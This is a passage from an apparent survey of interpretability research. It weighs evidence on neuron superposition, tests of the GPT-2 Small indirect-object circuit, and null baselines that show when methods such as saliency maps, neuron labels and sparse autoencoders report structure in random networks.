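Another way to reduce the dependence on labels is to look at a neuron's effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", which is arguably one job, although a list of the texts suggests two unrelated ones. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name.

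Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their method partly favors this result, because a neuron adds the same vector every time, up to its strength and sign. A different result was still possible, since that one vector could have raised the scores of two unrelated groups of words. However, the method tests something different from Cammarata's audit, because a neuron that responds to both programs and apostles would pass if it raised the score of "John" for both.

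They also confirmed that facts are spread over many neurons, which was one of the original reasons for giving up on analyzing single neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact, whereas a network that stored facts in arbitrary combinations of neurons could have used any of them.

Tigges and colleagues, in the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, come closest to what the field's critics have asked for. They name three findings that would have counted against neurons as units of explanation: that individual neurons rarely have a role of their own, that they respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description, or that the descriptions are too imprecise to predict when a neuron will be active. They then test for each in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends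 each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons.

Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. Most neurons had only one kind of causal role, or one kind that greatly outweighed the others. Given a neuron's description, a second language model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. Replacing a disabled neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage. The team's research agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

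Only some of these results bear on superposition. In the four-neuron example, a cat activates only half the neurons, so a network full of superposition could also work without most of its activations on any one input. The finding about causal roles is stronger evidence, because each neuron in that example has three equally important jobs, while most neurons in Qwen have one dominant job. The 95% is less impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. A description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from nearly everything else, but it might do badly if the other passages were about Utah. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

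### The same measure, opposite conclusions

The rebuttal by inneratom-ai used Tigges and colleagues' measure. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary (dense) models.

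Tigges and colleagues left out neurons in a part of the model that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of neurons kept under the companion paper's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. It is not yet known whether this also happens in the model Tigges and colleagues studied.

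Cammarata concludes that networks are already clean and inneratom-ai that they are not, but their numbers are compatible because they define "clean" differently. Cammarata mainly means that neurons have coherent functions, while inneratom-ai means that a model needs few neurons at a time. A model whose neurons all have coherent functions can still use 286,000 of them to choose one word, which would be far too many for a person to follow. The rebuttal therefore doesn't test the 90% estimate, although its author plans a labelling study that will.

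The same ambiguity explains much of the hostile reaction to the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Someone could accept both this figure and the 90%, because knowing what a neuron responds to is different from knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Nobody has a unit for "inner workings", so Hilton's figure can't be checked either and is best read as "almost nothing".

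Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Both commented before the companion paper came out, and that paper addresses part of Potts's complaint. Cammarata has said that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

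### Superposition in other parts of the network

Superposition might also be absent from the neurons but present elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to. Compression is more necessary there because neurons in every layer have to share the same limited dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Splitting a model's weights into components has also yielded fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

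Anthropic researchers still assume that superposition is real. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the idea that neurons are polysemantic. They then look for connections between unrelated parts of the model, a side effect of squeezing many features through the residual stream. They call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens, and suggested without further evidence that they were interference. In the new study, the team trains a one-layer transformer so they can measure what individual connections do.

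A critic could see the move from neurons to the residual stream as a patch. So far it looks like a fair one, because it narrows the hypothesis and adds a measurable prediction. It would become unfair if people kept citing the old evidence about polysemantic neurons to support a claim about the residual stream.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Cammarata's dispute is about whether features overlap. A more basic question is whether everything a network represents is a feature. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) uses a distinction that Smith drew in 2024. In the weak version of the hypothesis, networks represent some concepts as directions, while in the strong version they represent all concepts that way. Smith argued that this strong feature hypothesis could be wrong.

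The weak version has a lot of support, since probes and steering often work. But some of the field's largest plans depend on the strong version. If researchers want to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe, the list has to be complete, and even a million good examples don't show that it is.

It is also unclear what a complete list would contain. "Dog" might be one concept or a family of breeds. A network that represents three colours and three shapes could be using six features, but a large enough SAE may learn nine, one for each coloured shape. If researchers keep enlarging the dictionary, it can end up with an entry for every example, which would explain nothing. Some parts of a computation may not correspond to anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and collecting the texts on which the counter is high would not reveal what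 it does.

Hewitt tests two more precise statements, which Olah set out in 2024. The first is that a stronger version of a feature is the same direction with a larger magnitude. Hewitt challenges this by training a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. The second is that a network combines features by adding their directions. Hewitt challenges this with two vectors that each steer the model towards one task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third.

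These are real counterexamples, and researchers could produce them only because Olah had said what being linear would involve. But Hewitt used an optimiser to search for vectors with these properties, and the model may never use such directions when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt answers that vectors from SAEs or from averaging activations are no more natural, and that anyone who disagrees should define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. This demand is reasonable, because without such a definition a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not really a feature, and then the strong hypothesis can't be wrong.

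### Was the claim precise enough?

One can read this history as science working properly, since Cammarata helped to make a claim, went back to the evidence, found that the claim failed a specific test and said so in public. Critics would read it as evidence that the terms are too loose, because researchers looked at neurons for years and came to opposite conclusions about them, and that reading is also possible.

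Each reading fits a different claim. The claim about the car circuit was precise enough to be wrong, because it implied that some later neuron would read the hidden signal. But no correction appeared for six years, although the test needed little more than the network's weights, which researchers had from the start. The general claim, that networks store more features than they have neurons, was much harder to refute, because someone would have to count features and nobody has agreed how. The failure of the car circuit doesn't refute it, since other circuits might still turn up.

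The delay did hurt the field. Researchers spent much of their effort on SAEs, partly because they believed neurons were too tangled to interpret, but Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for describing a model's computation. SAEs may still be useful for the residual stream, which has no neurons.

Cammarata's position is easier to refute than superposition was, because a single good example would be enough. The example would need a group of neurons whose individual functions are unrelated to some concept, and a later neuron that detects the concept from their combination. Deleting only that combination should then stop the later neuron from detecting the concept. A few such circuits would show that the phenomenon exists, and a search through randomly chosen neurons would show how common it is.

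The 90% figure needs a different test. Researchers could fix the activation threshold in advance and give judges the texts that activate each neuron. They could hide fake neurons among the real ones, each made by combining texts from two randomly chosen neurons. The 90% would be strong evidence that the real neurons are coherent if judges rejected nearly all the fakes, but it would mean very little if they found a single function for most of them.

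The choice of test texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation passes if it helps someone predict the model's behavior better than they could by reading the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar inputs like these, and a neuron's weak or rare second function is most likely to matter on them.

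## Can the standard tests reject a wrong circuit?

Even if every neuron had one clear job, researchers would still have to find out which parts of a network work together to produce an answer. A circuit claim identifies those parts. The most studied one for a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in several ways, and other researchers have since retested it, so the results are a good guide to which mistakes the field's tests can detect.

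### The indirect-object circuit

A reader who sees "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" expects "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher score (logit) than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this type. The average gap between the two scores, called the logit difference, was 3.56.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds all the names so far, discards any that has appeared twice, and outputs the one that is left. They assign the work to three main classes of attention head:

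- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for "subject") act at the last word. They pick up this signal and steer the next class of heads away from "John".
- **Name mover heads** also act at the last word. They copy whichever name they attend to, which is now usually "Mary".

Four other classes bring the total to 26 heads. Previous token heads and induction heads give the model a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers take over when the ordinary ones stop working.

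The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly changed the logit difference, then for heads that influenced those, and so on. They also checked what individual heads do. If the three name movers copy names, they should promote any name they are fed. That name was among the five tokens they promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

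The account leaves out the MLP layers. Disabling any one of them except the first did little harm, but disabling all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the role of these layers for future work.

### Scoring one part at a time

Researchers often summarise an activation-patching experiment as a single number. They run the model on a normal ("clean") prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with "Anna" in place of the second "John". Then they run the corrupted prompt again, but copy in one part's activation from the clean run. If LD is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the score is

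score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and that patching one head raises the corrupted prompt's logit difference to 2.0. The score is (2.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.5, so patching this head alone restores half of what the corruption removed. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to such measures, warns that a high score doesn't show that the part is sufficient by itself, or that no other set of parts would do as well.

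The score also depends on what researchers measure. Lan and colleagues note that switching from logits to probabilities can change which parts appear most important. For example, a head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount gets a score of zero on the logit difference, which measures only how the model chooses between the two names. But the head does make the model more likely to say "Mary" at all, because both names gain on every other word, and a measure based on probability would show this.

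### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a whole circuit, researchers need to run it without the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next.

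"Interpretability in the Wild" measured faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit. The gap was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

The team also built a cruder circuit as a baseline, without the backup or negative name movers, and its gap was only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, this circuit was at least as good as the full one, despite its known omissions.

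Redundancy explains how a circuit can omit parts of the model's real mechanism and still test well. When the team knocked out all the ordinary name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup name movers took over. In an extreme case, a network might have two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task, and a circuit containing just one would be perfectly faithful. But removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model would make the circuit fail, while the model would still work.

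The completeness test checks for this kind of difference. The team couldn't try removing every set of heads, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested a sample. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, their circuit stayed close to the model and the crude one did not. They then searched for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. On this harder test the full circuit did about as badly as the crude one. The paper reports that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

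Minimality requires every part to matter in some situation. For each head, there should be a set of other heads such that, once they are removed, also removing that head clearly changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed, but the standard was lenient. The researchers could pick a set that brought out each head's effect, and some heads passed even though removing them changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

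The team also used the circuit to predict that if the model works by discarding repeated names, it should struggle when both names appear twice. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. This is better evidence for the proposed procedure than the 87%, because the prediction could easily have failed. It is weaker as evidence for the particular heads. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit, and they found that the S-inhibition heads also responded to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't explain.

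### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit contains the right parts, but not whether the researcher is right about what each part does. *Causal Scrubbing*, from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang's team worked, describes a method for testing both.

In one of its examples, a network reads three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and part C is irrelevant. The test has four steps:

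1. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram and matches each step in it to a part of the network.
2. The diagram determines which internal values should be interchangeable. Given (5, 6, 7) or (8, 0, 4), A should carry the same information, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B should not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's value shouldn't matter on any input.
3. Starting from the output and working backwards, the researcher replaces each value with one from a randomly chosen input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Many parts get values from different inputs at the same time.
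4. The researcher repeats this many times and compares the network's average performance with its normal performance. Any loss counts against the hypothesis.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Its researchers had already studied this model less systematically. They claimed that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. The sequences "(()())" and "())(()" both pass the first pair of checks, but only the first is balanced. Under this hypothesis, swapping the two heads' values between these sequences should not make the model less accurate. It would if those heads also carried information about the order of the brackets.

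The researchers' second application of scrubbing was to induction heads in a two-layer language model. They improved their explanation in stages, making it more specific and testing how much of the model's behaviour it still explained. Used this way, scrubbing makes an explanation harder to vary, because each added detail permits more swaps and so more ways for the explanation to fail.

A vague hypothesis, on the other hand, passes easily. The claim only that every part of the network matters permits no swaps, so performance can't fall. A good scrubbing score therefore means little unless one also knows how much the hypothesis ruled out. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the method can't reject every wrong hypothesis, because it checks which inputs a part treats alike, not how the part represents them. A part that signals "greater than 3" would pass the same test as one that signals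 "3 or less", since both sort inputs into the same two groups.

### Hypothesis tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. Independence requires the model's performance without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's performance. Minimality requires each connection in the circuit to matter more than most connections added at random.

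They tried these on six circuits. Two came from compiled models, in which software translates a simple program directly into a transformer's weights, so that the right circuit is known. The other four were circuits that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
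| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that the tests don't reject every circuit. The induction and docstring circuits came from toy models, and neither of the circuits from GPT-2 Small passed any strict test.

Some failures are more serious than others. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse will fail, and one that makes large errors in both directions equally often could pass. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the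 equivalence and independence tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes when the test detects no problem, and the team did not measure how often these tests miss a real problem.

They also ran a looser test of whether a circuit is more faithful than random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that circuits are arbitrary groups of parts that happened to fit.

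Another test measured the damage from removing a circuit. For both GPT-2 circuits, patching over the circuit did more damage than patching over the entire model. This happened when the replacement values came from similar sentences, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

### How the score depends on the test

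Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) looked at this sensitivity more closely in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then remeasured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit, changing one choice at a time.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those words, which is closer to the original hypothesis, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the correct name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Scores fell when they ablated at every word, or took replacement values from one other sentence instead of an average. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the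 circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4/4.1, or about 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to about 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on the real data as well. But this method hides how much the prompts differ, because a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

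Critics could reasonably say that with so many options, a researcher can find one that makes almost any circuit look good. Miller and colleagues conclude instead that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Replacing them with averages preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

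Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a compiled model that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. An earlier study had marked three circuit-finding algorithms wrong for omitting such connections, because its answer key assumed zeroing while the algorithms used replacement. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key that also assumed replacement, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

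A faithfulness score can count against a circuit only if the researcher has said under which ablation the circuit should remain faithful. If the researcher chooses the ablation after seeing the results, the score is much weaker evidence.

### A shared benchmark

One way to take the choice out of researchers' hands is to have everyone use the same test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed the tasks, models and replacement inputs, and kept some test data private. They define faithfulness as

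f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, so the benchmark has two measures. Both test a method on circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's connections. The circuit performance ratio is the average of f, and is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance is the average of |1 − f|, and is closer to zero, the best possible score, for circuits that behave more like the model, including its mistakes.

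The tests can clearly separate good methods from random selection. Random circuits had distances of about 0.7. The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection instead of trying them one by one. On the indirect-object task, its distances were between 0.01 and 0.04 across four models. On difficult school science questions, the best distance was worse, at 0.18.

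A low distance still doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task and measured how often each method ranked a real circuit connection above one outside the circuit. The best method did so 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Patching each connection individually gave the lowest distance of any method on GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but was right only 28% of the time in the model with the known circuit. This contrast may be exaggerated, because the two models are different and the researchers used fewer examples for this slow method. Mueller and colleagues also note that the effect of removing connections one by one may not predict the effect of removing them together.

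*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight new methods to its circuit-finding track. One team averaged the results of several existing methods, and another discarded connections that seemed to help on some samples and hurt on others. Both improved on earlier scores, but distance fell only slightly because the best methods had already brought it close to zero on the easier tasks. The averaging method reached a performance ratio of 2.43 on GPT-2 Small, meaning its circuits separated the two names much more strongly than the model does. These circuits therefore describe the model poorly, even though they do the task well. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (June 2026) still treated gradient-based attribution patching as the best of the methods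 that rely on interventions.

The benchmark also tests claims about algorithms. One hypothesis is that models add two-digit numbers as children do, by carrying the one. If so, a model should carry a one when it adds 17 and 25, but not when it adds 30 and 47. Copying the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Using the method that did best overall, Mueller and colleagues got the predicted answer in at most 65% of cases with one model and 35% with another. For a similar hypothesis about multiple-choice questions, that models first work out the position of the right answer, the figures reached 84% and 88%. The addition results count against the claim that the carry is in the places searched, but they can't show whether these models add in some other way or the method failed to find the carry.

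### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

All these methods are shortcuts, and researchers need them for a mathematical reason. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the full network, either on one input or on all of them, is NP-hard even for simple networks made only of ReLU neurons. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

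The proof turns another hard problem, deciding whether a crowd contains k people who all know each other, into a circuit problem. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists. For a group of five, that is 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 neurons. Anyone who could always find the smallest circuit quickly could therefore solve the crowd problem quickly.

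The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. No efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms, or guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of it. Limiting properties such as layer width or circuit size doesn't help either.

The result is more precise than Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from complexity, but also narrower. It is about all possible networks, including ones designed to be difficult, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues call their work preliminary and recommend looking for methods that exploit such structure. The proof also leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could always find a circuit no more than, say, twice the smallest possible size. Checking a circuit can also be much easier than finding one, since a researcher can see whether a proposed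 circuit gives the right output on one input just by running it.

Researchers who find a sufficient circuit will often be unable to prove that there isn't a smaller one. The smallest sufficient circuit may not be what they want, though. In GPT-2 Small, it would probably omit the backup name movers, which help the model compensate for damage.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic introduced a way to trace circuits in larger models without choosing a task and searching for the parts that perform it. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret. They substitute it for those layers to make a "replacement model", then run a prompt and trace how features affect one another and the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the output.

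The researchers make the tracing manageable by freezing the attention patterns, so each head keeps attending to the same words. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, the features then influence one another linearly, which lets researchers calculate how much each feature contributes to the next.

Freezing attention would hide much of the indirect-object circuit, because the central step is the S-inhibition heads making the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A graph with attention frozen could show the name "Mary" travelling to the output, but not why the model outputs that name and not the other.

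A graph is also primarily a description of the replacement model. According to Knowledge Atlas, the replacement model with the largest transcoder matched the original model's top prediction on 50% of prompts. This figure doesn't measure how many prompts the graphs explain, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and a graph can get some steps right even when the final predictions differ. But it does mean nobody should assume, without checking, that a graph describes the original model.

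Researchers check a graph by perturbing the original model. In the Dallas example, suppressing the "Texas" feature should weaken the features that follow it in the graph and make "Austin" less likely. If both happen, that supports the step, but the graph may still omit other routes to the answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released a version for public models, says the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

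### Which errors the tests can catch

The tests can and do reject circuits. They can show that a circuit is no better than a random one, contains many unnecessary connections, or stops matching the model when researchers remove the same parts from both. Causal scrubbing and similar swapping tests can also reject an account of what the parts do, if it is specific enough to determine which values are interchangeable.

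The standard tests are much worse at confirming that a circuit is right than at rejecting a wrong one. A circuit can score high on faithfulness while missing backup components, as Wang and colleagues' own baseline did, and several different circuits may fit equally well. An intervention can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Even a failure is hard to interpret if the researcher never specified the ablation, because a defender can always say that it tested a different task.

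The claim about the indirect-object circuit could be tested, and its strict form failed. Wang and colleagues found the first failure themselves, and two years later Shi and colleagues confirmed that the circuit is neither equivalent to the model nor minimal. The weaker claim that the circuit's heads account for much of the model's choice of name has survived. Mueller and colleagues still rely on it, and start one of their benchmark's tests from the heads that Wang's team identified.

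## Do the methods find structure where there is none?

Compiled models and planted circuits show whether a method can find a mechanism known to exist. Researchers also need null baselines, which show what the method reports when there is nothing to find. If it reports as much structure on a null baseline as on a real network, its findings about the real network are poor evidence.

### The dead salmon

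The best-known null baseline is the dead salmon in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). A brain scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal from each. The team showed the salmon photographs and compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times.

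The search covered 8,064 voxels, so about eight should pass that threshold even if the scanner records only noise. Sixteen passed, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Clusters form easily because neighbouring voxels have similar signals, and standard processing makes them more similar by blurring the image. Many neuroscientists relied on a minimum cluster size to screen out false positives, but the team's journal article about the scan cites a simulation in which a common combination of threshold and cluster size gave "significant" clusters in pure noise almost every time.

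The remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the threshold by that number, so keeping the risk of any false positive below 5% would require a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006, for each voxel. This is too strict when voxels are correlated. Bennett and colleagues therefore used two other corrections, one that limits the chance of any false positive while allowing for the smoothness of the image, and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Neither correction left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

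*Go Figure*, an article about scientific images, says people often misread the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable. The fault was in one step of the analysis, and every major software package already included a fix.

Some false positives in interpretability are easy to remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a language model with random weights as it reads 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's internal measurements correlate with whether a review is favourable, but these correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Results from probes are harder to deal with. A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and it can do so legitimately, because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them. The baseline for a probe on a trained network is therefore the accuracy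 of a probe on a random network, which may be well above 50%.

### Saliency maps and edge detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to saliency maps. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards until nothing learned was left. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change in both cases.

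Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back to the image, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network.

Other methods gave mixed results. In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. But when the team compared these maps with the original, taking into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately as layers were randomised. Such methods roughly multiply the image by the gradient, so the image shows through even if the gradient is random, and anyone judging by eye would have missed the change.

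*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the 2018 tests depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The task matters because any method that traces outlines will highlight the right thing in a photograph of a single bird. The 2018 experiments show that a convincing map of one object is very weak evidence, but not that guided backpropagation ignores the network on every task.

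### The BERT neuron with three meanings

Labelling a neuron by the texts that activate it most strongly is closer to the field's current practice. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Neuron 221 responded most strongly to different things in different datasets: in Quora questions, to the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia sentences, to dated historical events; and in novels, to characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

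The team then measured how readily people see patterns. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the team had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets drawn at random, 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, meaning an arbitrary combination of neurons. The high figure for neurons therefore doesn't show that they are more meaningful than random directions. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to have something in common.

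The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions). "Neuron" here also means one coordinate of the vector that BERT's last layer produces and, as with the residual stream, there was little reason to expect a single coordinate to be special. The result therefore doesn't refute the 2026 claims about MLP neurons, although those claims would be stronger with the same comparison to random directions.

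Some patterns did hold across datasets. For about 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily rarer, in all four collections of text as the neuron's activation rose. This would almost never happen by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which would have shown at once that the label "questions about songs" did not hold across them.

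### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Language models usually label the items in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A model then uses each label to predict where the item will be active in other texts, and the accuracy of these predictions is the item's interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed such scores for SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a further control, they replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the method can report no structure when there is none to find.

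The random networks still contained the text. They turn "Colombia" into the same vector every time, and later layers scramble that vector in a consistent way. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

so the directions change but the same few features are active. An SAE can find the new direction for "Colombia", and the label will be correct. In the team's experiments with small random networks, this kind of structure also survived non-linear layers and sometimes became more pronounced.

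A good score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned something, even though these SAEs' results on the random networks were not wrong. Another measure, the number of different words that activate an item, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In random networks, items tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider variety in later layers. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of networks trained on chess, in which SAEs recovered much more from trained networks than from random ones. Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues likewise saw a clearer gap in small models than in larger ones, which are the models people most want to understand.

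### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

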